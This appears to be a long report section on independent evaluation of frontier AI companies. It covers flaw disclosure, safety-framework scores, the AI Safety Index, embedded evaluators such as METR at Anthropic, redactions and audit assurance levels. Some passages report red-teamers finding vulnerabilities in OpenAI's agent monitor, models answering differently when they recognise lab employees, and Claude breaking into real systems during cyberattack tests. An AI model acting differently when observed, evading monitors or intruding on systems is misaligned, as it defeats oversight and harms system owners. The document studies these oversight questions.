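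It can be just as hard to tell whether a company acted because of an outside finding. Anthropic removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application soon after Ahmed and colleagues reported extracting books from the model, but the two events may well have been unconnected. Under the Harvard definition, the removal would count as a response only if Anthropic had publicly linked it to the finding.

Some findings were only a few months old when the study appeared, and a company may have disputed others. If a flaw is in a model with downloadable weights, the developer can release a better version but cannot change the copies people already have.

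The study could also make companies look better than they are, because it counts a failed mitigation as a response if the company announces it properly. It also leaves out findings that never became public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes exit clauses that let a developer block adverse findings, so that readers learn only that a review took place.

The Belfer Center team finds limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in ways outsiders can attribute and verify.

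### How a better study could tell

Evaluators who kept a record of their prompts, settings and model version could start by repeating the original tests on each later version to see whether the flaw is still there. They should add new prompts of the same kind, in case the company has trained the model on the published ones.

A flaw may disappear because the new model is generally better rather than because someone reported it. To measure the effect of reporting, evaluators could collect minor flaws, report a random half to the developer immediately and withhold the rest for 90 days. Withholding serious flaws would be irresponsible. If ordinary updates remove 30% of flaws in that time and reporting raises this to 50%, evaluators would need about 93 flaws in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about 186 in total, slightly more than the 179 significant findings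 in the Harvard study.

Rerunning a test can show that a flaw is gone, but learning when and why the company removed it would require access to the company's records. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and an oversight body, and giving the public a structured statement of what the evaluators examined, the overall result and its limitations. If the oversight body also recorded fixes, it could announce how many flaws companies had fixed (for example, 120 of 179) without describing any safeguards.

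*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* discusses a more public arrangement, in which evaluators publish their recommendations alongside the developer's responses. Detailed reports would let readers judge whether the developer's promised actions were adequate, but they take more work and could expose vulnerabilities.

### Reporting a flaw

Software companies have a routine, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, for handling flaws that outsiders find. A researcher reports the flaw privately, the company fixes it, and both sides publish the details after an agreed period. Most of these steps change when the routine is applied to AI.

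| Step | Software | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Document the flaw | Instructions that reliably trigger it | Prompts, model version and settings, plus how often the flaw appears |
| Report it | To the maker, or to a coordinator such as CERT at Carnegie Mellon University | Often to several developers, because one jailbreak may work on many models |
| Assess it | The maker reproduces the flaw and rates its severity | The developer may first have to decide whether the behaviour is a flaw at all |
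| Fix it | Usually a patch | Retraining, a filter or restricted access, which may only make the flaw rarer |
| Confirm the fix | The old instructions no longer work | Many repeated trials, with new prompts as well as old ones |
| Publish | An advisory, usually with a CVE number that identifies the flaw | A public report that lets other developers check their own models |

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The systems differed widely in the reports they accepted and the information they collected. One OpenAI form had seven fields, while the form from MITRE, a US non-profit, had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Many researchers did not know companies' reporting channels existed, and some published jailbreaks on social media instead.

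Collecting some kinds of evidence can be legally risky. A researcher who gets an image generator to produce child sexual abuse material may break the law by keeping the result, whatever the purpose. Only one of the 12 systems had guidance on this.

The group consulted 49 experts and built a single form to replace the repeated paperwork. A reporter first answers a few questions about the type of flaw, and the answers determine the later questions. Only six fields are compulsory. After eight steps, the system produces a standard report that software can read and the reporter can download or send to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop the system.

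If every report had a permanent number, as software flaws do, a company could cite that number when it announced a fix. Researchers could then tell which finding had prompted the fix, although a reporting form cannot make a company reply.

### Scoring the promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the written safety commitments that 12 companies made after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Its authors work at SaferAI, which is a non-profit, not a university. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept.

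The authors scored each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A statement that a company "may" do something scored lower than a statement that it "will". The authors published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so readers can check any score they disagree with.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion would score 54%. To illustrate with two criteria, if company A scores 90% and 0%, and company B scores 0% and 90%, each averages 45%, but a company that copied the best of both would score 90%. At least one company has made each promise counted in the 54%, but that doesn't show that one company could keep them all.

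All 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings. G42, one of the partners behind K2 Think, scored 90% for external audit because it committed to annual checks on whether it was following its framework. The authors disclose that SaferAI helped write that framework. Anthropic scored 75% for promising roughly annual third-party reviews, but these would cover only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked.

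Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments. In February 2025, xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards. In August, it said only that it "may" give outsiders fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind changed one threshold from roughly doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Neither company clearly justified the changes. Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, but published extensive reasons.

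### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (summer 2026 edition) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing, using evidence available by 3 June. Six of the seven reviewers are academics, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Robert Trager of Oxford. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and their individual grades stay confidential.

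Five of the nine companies also appear in the SaferAI study.

| Company | SaferAI, overall (2025) | Index, safety frameworks (2026) | Index, overall (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two sets of scores are not independent, because the index uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and draws on SaferAI's evidence. The panel still assigns the index's grades.

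Small differences between grades mean little. The index converts letters to numbers, averages the reviewers' grades in each area, and averages the six areas. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The report lists the grade as C in its table but C+ in the text. If four reviewers graded an area and one raised OpenAI's grade by a full letter, its overall score would rise by 0.04 (1/4 × 1/6), enough to change the overall grade.

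In the winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic scored best in every area. In the next edition, in summer 2026, OpenAI led on risk assessment. Meta's overall grade rose between the two editions, while the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. The institute kept 35 indicators and added two, on major safety incidents and military use, so some of the changes may come from the new questions. A new reviewer also joined the panel.

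The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. If every company measures itself against the others, a company that lowers its standards can give the others a reason to lower theirs.

### Promises and conduct

Both sets of scores rely heavily on what companies write about themselves. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a careful company with a short document may score worse than a careless one with a long document. A company can also earn points for promising an audit and then choose a weak auditor. The Future of Life Institute cannot independently verify companies' claims either, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful.

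The index includes some evidence of conduct, such as benchmark results, lawsuits and safety incidents. For example, reviewers found the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. One of the other indicators records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, so companies can lose credit for disagreeing with a policy.

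Outsiders can test a promise more directly when it has a visible result. Six of 18 companies that had promised to publish safety frameworks had not done so when Stelling and colleagues wrote. Two of the six, Mistral and Z.ai, still had none in June 2026. xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card.

A company can also change a promise before anyone checks whether it was kept. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded those thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them. A reader who had only the final version would see no broken promise, though the sequence does not prove that the results prompted the change.

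On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting a different commitment, under the White House Accord.

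Researchers can also follow companies over time by checking whether they act on recommendations. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) urged Google DeepMind to publish its full whistleblowing policy. A year later, the institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs.

### Who now has to respond?

The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. In October, the administration's AI task force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December, the task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White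 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

Some state and European duties are binding.

| Source of the duty | Status in early December 2026 | What companies have to do |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with a deadline of 31 December for auditors | Hire outside auditors |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
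| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish safety policies and report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act | In force, with Commission enforcement powers since August 2026 | For models with systemic risk, assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents |

The Future of Life Institute also lists Illinois's SB 315 among state laws in force or due to take effect. Any federal bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

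California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A regulator can enforce a firm promise much more easily than a phrase like "we may consider", so the law could encourage companies to promise less. The EU duties concern risks and serious incidents, so an academic's published finding does not by itself oblige a company to respond.

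According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating an industry organisation to test advanced models before release. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed one similar to the body that regulates American stockbrokers.

Auditors also need something definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies do not yet make structured, standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and that researchers have no settled way to measure it. An auditor can still confirm that a company ran the tests it promised or fixed a reported jailbreak. But the auditor's view on whether the remaining risk is acceptable would mostly be another opinion, so Cotra wants companies to publish the underlying evidence.

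The Belfer Center team recommends borrowing formal response and follow-up procedures from industries such as transport and finance. Under US law, for example, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to reply in writing to a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board. The Secretary may refuse to carry it out but must give reasons.

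## What makes an outside check trustworthy?

An outside check deserves trust if it would probably have given a different result if the claim were false. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that an evaluator never flags a safe one. If the evaluator catches 60 of the dangerous models, it clears 940 models, of which 40, or about 4%, are dangerous. If it catches only 10, it clears 990, of which 90, or about 9%, are dangerous. That is only slightly lower than the 10% a reader would have assumed without any evaluation.

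Readers can't tell from a verdict of "no problems found" alone which of these evaluators wrote it. Many will go by reputation, which may have little to do with how many problems an evaluator catches.

### Whom people trust

University researchers have a fairly good reputation. In June 2018, for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how much confidence they had in various groups to develop AI in the best interests of the public. Half had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, compared with 49% for the US military and 44% for technology companies.

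In autumn 2022, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Queensland, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries for *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. Between 76% and 82% had confidence in their country's universities, research institutions and defence organisations to develop, use and govern AI in the public's interest. Fewer had confidence in governments and businesses.

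Neither survey included a question about who should test AI. In both, respondents rated the armed forces about as highly as universities, so they were probably rating the institutions in general rather than their skill at finding flaws in a model. Both teams also finished collecting answers before ChatGPT was released.

An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could show people an evaluation and randomly vary both its quality and the name of the organisation that carried it out. Kesselheim and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the funders of drug trials, and physicians trusted company-funded trials less regardless of quality. If the public trusts university evaluations more regardless of quality, a weak academic evaluation will get more credit than it deserves.

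### AEF-1 and the open letter

Evaluators have tried to write down what would justify trust in their work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions of access, independence and transparency for an outside evaluation. Early adopters include the non-profits METR, Transluce and SecureBio.

On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter about embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access close to that of senior staff. More than 100 people signed it. They set five conditions:

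- Independence: AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses conflicts of interest.
- Several evaluators: each company embeds more than one organisation, with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
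- Transparency: evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact only within a set time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
- Protection from retaliation: evaluators do not face lawsuits or lose their funding because they chose a reasonable method or reached an unflattering conclusion.
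- Access: evaluators can use the same systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff one to one.

The signatories include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which could get more work if companies accepted the conditions. They describe embedding as a supplement to broader access for independent researchers.

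The permitted reasons for redaction are broad. Almost anything about how a company trains its models could count as intellectual property, so a company could meet the transparency condition while redacting the most important evidence.

### What the companies have offered

Six days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down and proposed embedded evaluators to verify that it had done so. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Amodei offered the evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish. Anthropic could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

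Two academics told Krywko that the plan had serious weaknesses. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thought auditors would struggle to criticise people they had befriended over Friday drinks. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also argued that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But auditors who talk to the staff every day will get to know them, which makes the problem harder to avoid. A company or evaluator could rotate the auditors, but the replacements would know less.

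In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team's six members had company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open models. It therefore has more than one evaluator, as requested in the letter. But in December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a multi-year business partnership under which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. This appears to be the kind of "other significant commercial business" that the letter rules out. Anthropic's own criteria forbid evaluators from holding equity in the company.

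OpenAI has signed agreements with four assessors, although Mowshowitz judged that these fell short of Altman's pledge. Before then, according to METR's *Updates*, OpenAI had let one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend three weeks attacking the system that monitors its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this.

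### METR's two kinds of review

METR is a non-profit funded by donations, not a university. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and few academic groups have that much money. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and free use of their models. Its work at Anthropic is the best recent test of what deep access adds to an outside check.

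| | October 2026 review | November 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Was the risk from misalignment low? | How much faster is Anthropic improving its models? |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews, over 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or redact | To redact non-public information |
| Redactions | None | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
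| Main conclusion | Probably, mainly because the models' abilities were limited | About twice as fast, though 1.3 or three times would not be surprising |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of that report. Their best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk low in July 2026. But they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

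People who read the private version saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, and estimated that the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

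When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later improvement look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The benchmarks are also nearly saturated and cover well-specified tasks, so a doubling on the index does not mean that the models became useful twice as fast.

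METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, then without AI it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace. AI's share of the acceleration matters most for the worry that AI will soon improve itself, and outsiders have the least evidence for it. METR did report that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training.

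### What the private report revealed

The deeper access also changed how METR read one of Anthropic's claims. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

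"Not yet by a factor of 2" fits both 1.97 and 1.2, so an ordinary reader could not have known which was closer to the actual figure. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The timing does not show that the review changed Anthropic's mind.

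METR (2026) had also disagreed with Anthropic in May, when it reviewed the same section of the February report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. After Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR published an updated review alongside the original, with an appendix listing the differences. Publishing both versions takes little effort and lets readers see whether a reviewer softened its criticism after the company responded.

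### What readers could not check

Anthropic said its redactions in November removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but must rely on METR's judgement about what it means. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent evaluator might have read it differently.

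Anthropic's reason for the redactions may be good. If faster AI development is dangerous, publishing instructions for it could put the public at risk. But the company also benefits commercially from keeping this information secret, and outsiders cannot tell which passages it removed for which reason. A second evaluator with the same access could help by reporting whether it reached the same conclusion, without publishing the evidence. A confidential panel of academics, like the one Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for conference papers, could do the same.

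METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models' abilities and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway through the work, before METR had reached a conclusion. This was a more serious limit than a redaction, because it left METR with no finding on the question. A company that wants to prove it has slowed down would presumably have to show how it uses its computing power.

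METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Wagner described Meta's election research as "independence by permission", a phrase that fits this arrangement fairly well.

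### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure access to company operations produces useful results. An evaluator with access still has to choose a test that could expose a problem, run it properly and publish enough for others to judge the conclusion.

The kind of access an evaluator has can even distort a test. In August 2026, Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to, and that they tended to answer employees of AI laboratories more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator who uses an employee's account could see slightly better behaviour than a customer does. Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley computer scientist who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the visible reasoning of newer models no longer shows when they have recognised the person.

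An outsider's request for material can help uncover problems before the outsider has examined anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyberattack tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting material for METR in August noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others of similar severity. If METR had asked only for a summary of the known incidents, the fourth might not have been found.

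In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for reporting incidents of this kind but points out that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified them. Embedded evaluators could help discover such incidents, but reproducing one would also require the companies to release transcripts and test environments.

Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues that publishing evidence also lets other scientists evaluate the evaluators. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, a company can hire a friendly evaluator and few people will notice. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face came close to her ideal, with an appendix on methods, but left out the prompts and code, which an academic reviewer would normally ask for.

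### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels, a scale for how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion. They differ from the access levels of Charnock and colleagues, which describe what a company gives its evaluators.

At AAL-1, the auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The group considers this the best of current practice and a suitable starting point for advanced AI in general. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the whole organisation, including models used only internally. The group recommends this as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further but are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

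METR's October review looks closest to AAL-1, since it relied on Anthropic's own report. The November assessment had some of the access that AAL-2 requires, but it covered only one question, and Anthropic dropped part of the plan. Neither could have ruled out deliberate deception. METR's conclusions are still useful, but only as an expert's honest judgement of what the company showed.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire. Each would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse automatically if one of them changed. Automated monitoring would look for changes between full audits. METR's November review of the July models appeared four days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so under such a rule readers would have had to ask very soon whether the review still applied.

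Several of the authors work for organisations that could carry out these audits, including METR. They recommend a separate body to inspect the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. If he is right, training enough auditors may take longer than writing the rules.

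### The case against outside evaluation

An outside evaluation can make a weak claim look stronger than it is. A company could truthfully announce that METR agreed with its rating of "low", but leave out that METR attributed that rating more to the models' limits than to the safeguards. Many people would notice only that an independent organisation had checked the claim.

Companies can also choose which checks take place. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that evaluations were voluntary, that their quality varied, and that evaluators without existing company relationships had limited access. METR's record also suggests that access depends heavily on these relationships. Of the 15 model evaluation reports on its list, METR produced 12 in partnership with developers, including all those on closed American models. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek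 and Alibaba's Qwen family, whose weights anyone can download.

Some critics argue that evaluators shift the burden of proof away from developers. If a company may release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, the public has to produce the evidence. An evaluator who finds nothing in ten days has not shown that the model is safe, but the release goes ahead. American law puts the burden on drug manufacturers, who have had to show since 1938 that a new drug is safe and since 1962 that it works. These critics think people who worry about AI should spend their time and money on getting similar laws passed, and that evaluations distract from that.

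The criticism is fair where a clean result leads only to good publicity. It is weaker as an argument for stopping evaluations. A law that made developers prove safety would need people who could judge the proof, and that skill takes time to develop, as it did when drug regulators learned to read clinical trials. Manheim adds in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that policymakers usually have to choose between imperfect evidence and none. He also complains that many academic projects do not release their code or results, which makes them no easier to check than a company's system card.

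An evaluator can reduce the risk of lending false credibility by stating what its test could have detected. Jurkovic and colleagues did this when they admitted they might have missed a higher risk. A developer could still leave the warning out of a press release, but anyone who looked up the review would find it.

### Comparing the evaluators

Each type of evaluator meets some of the letter's conditions more easily than others. The table describes typical cases, but individual organisations can differ greatly.

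| Condition | Universities | Non-profits | Government institutes | Commercial auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Usually choose their own questions, but may rely on company grants or credits | METR takes no payment for assessments, but needs companies' cooperation | Independent of companies, but not of their own government's aims | The client usually pays, and may buy other services |
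| Several evaluators | Many groups and disciplines, though few experts in the most dangerous abilities | Few organisations, often with the same funders | Ten members in the International Network, with few leading each test | Several firms could compete, but companies could pick the most lenient |
| Transparency | Normally publish methods; many omit code or data | Publish, subject to redactions in company work | Publish many results, but keep some tests private | The contract may decide |
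| Protection from retaliation | Tenure protects some staff, but not their model accounts | Donations help; companies can still withdraw access | Companies have little power over their budgets; ministers have more | A client can hire another firm |
| Access like senior staff's | Rare; most use public accounts or downloadable models | METR has something close to it at Anthropic | Pre-release testing at some companies, by agreement | Potentially deep, if the client agrees |

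Universities do best on choosing their questions and worst on access. Embedding academics in companies would solve the access problem, but it would give the companies some control over what the academics publish. If a company redacted a doctoral student's best evidence, the student might have no thesis left. A senior professor with a secure post could accept that risk more easily, but professors seldom have 11 weeks to spend in a company's office.

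Academics could instead check the embedded evaluators' work from outside. For example, a university group could use public benchmark scores for released models to estimate for itself how fast Anthropic's models have improved. The group might find out whether 1.9 or 1.4 is the better estimate of the acceleration, but it could not examine the 80% that METR attributes to AI.
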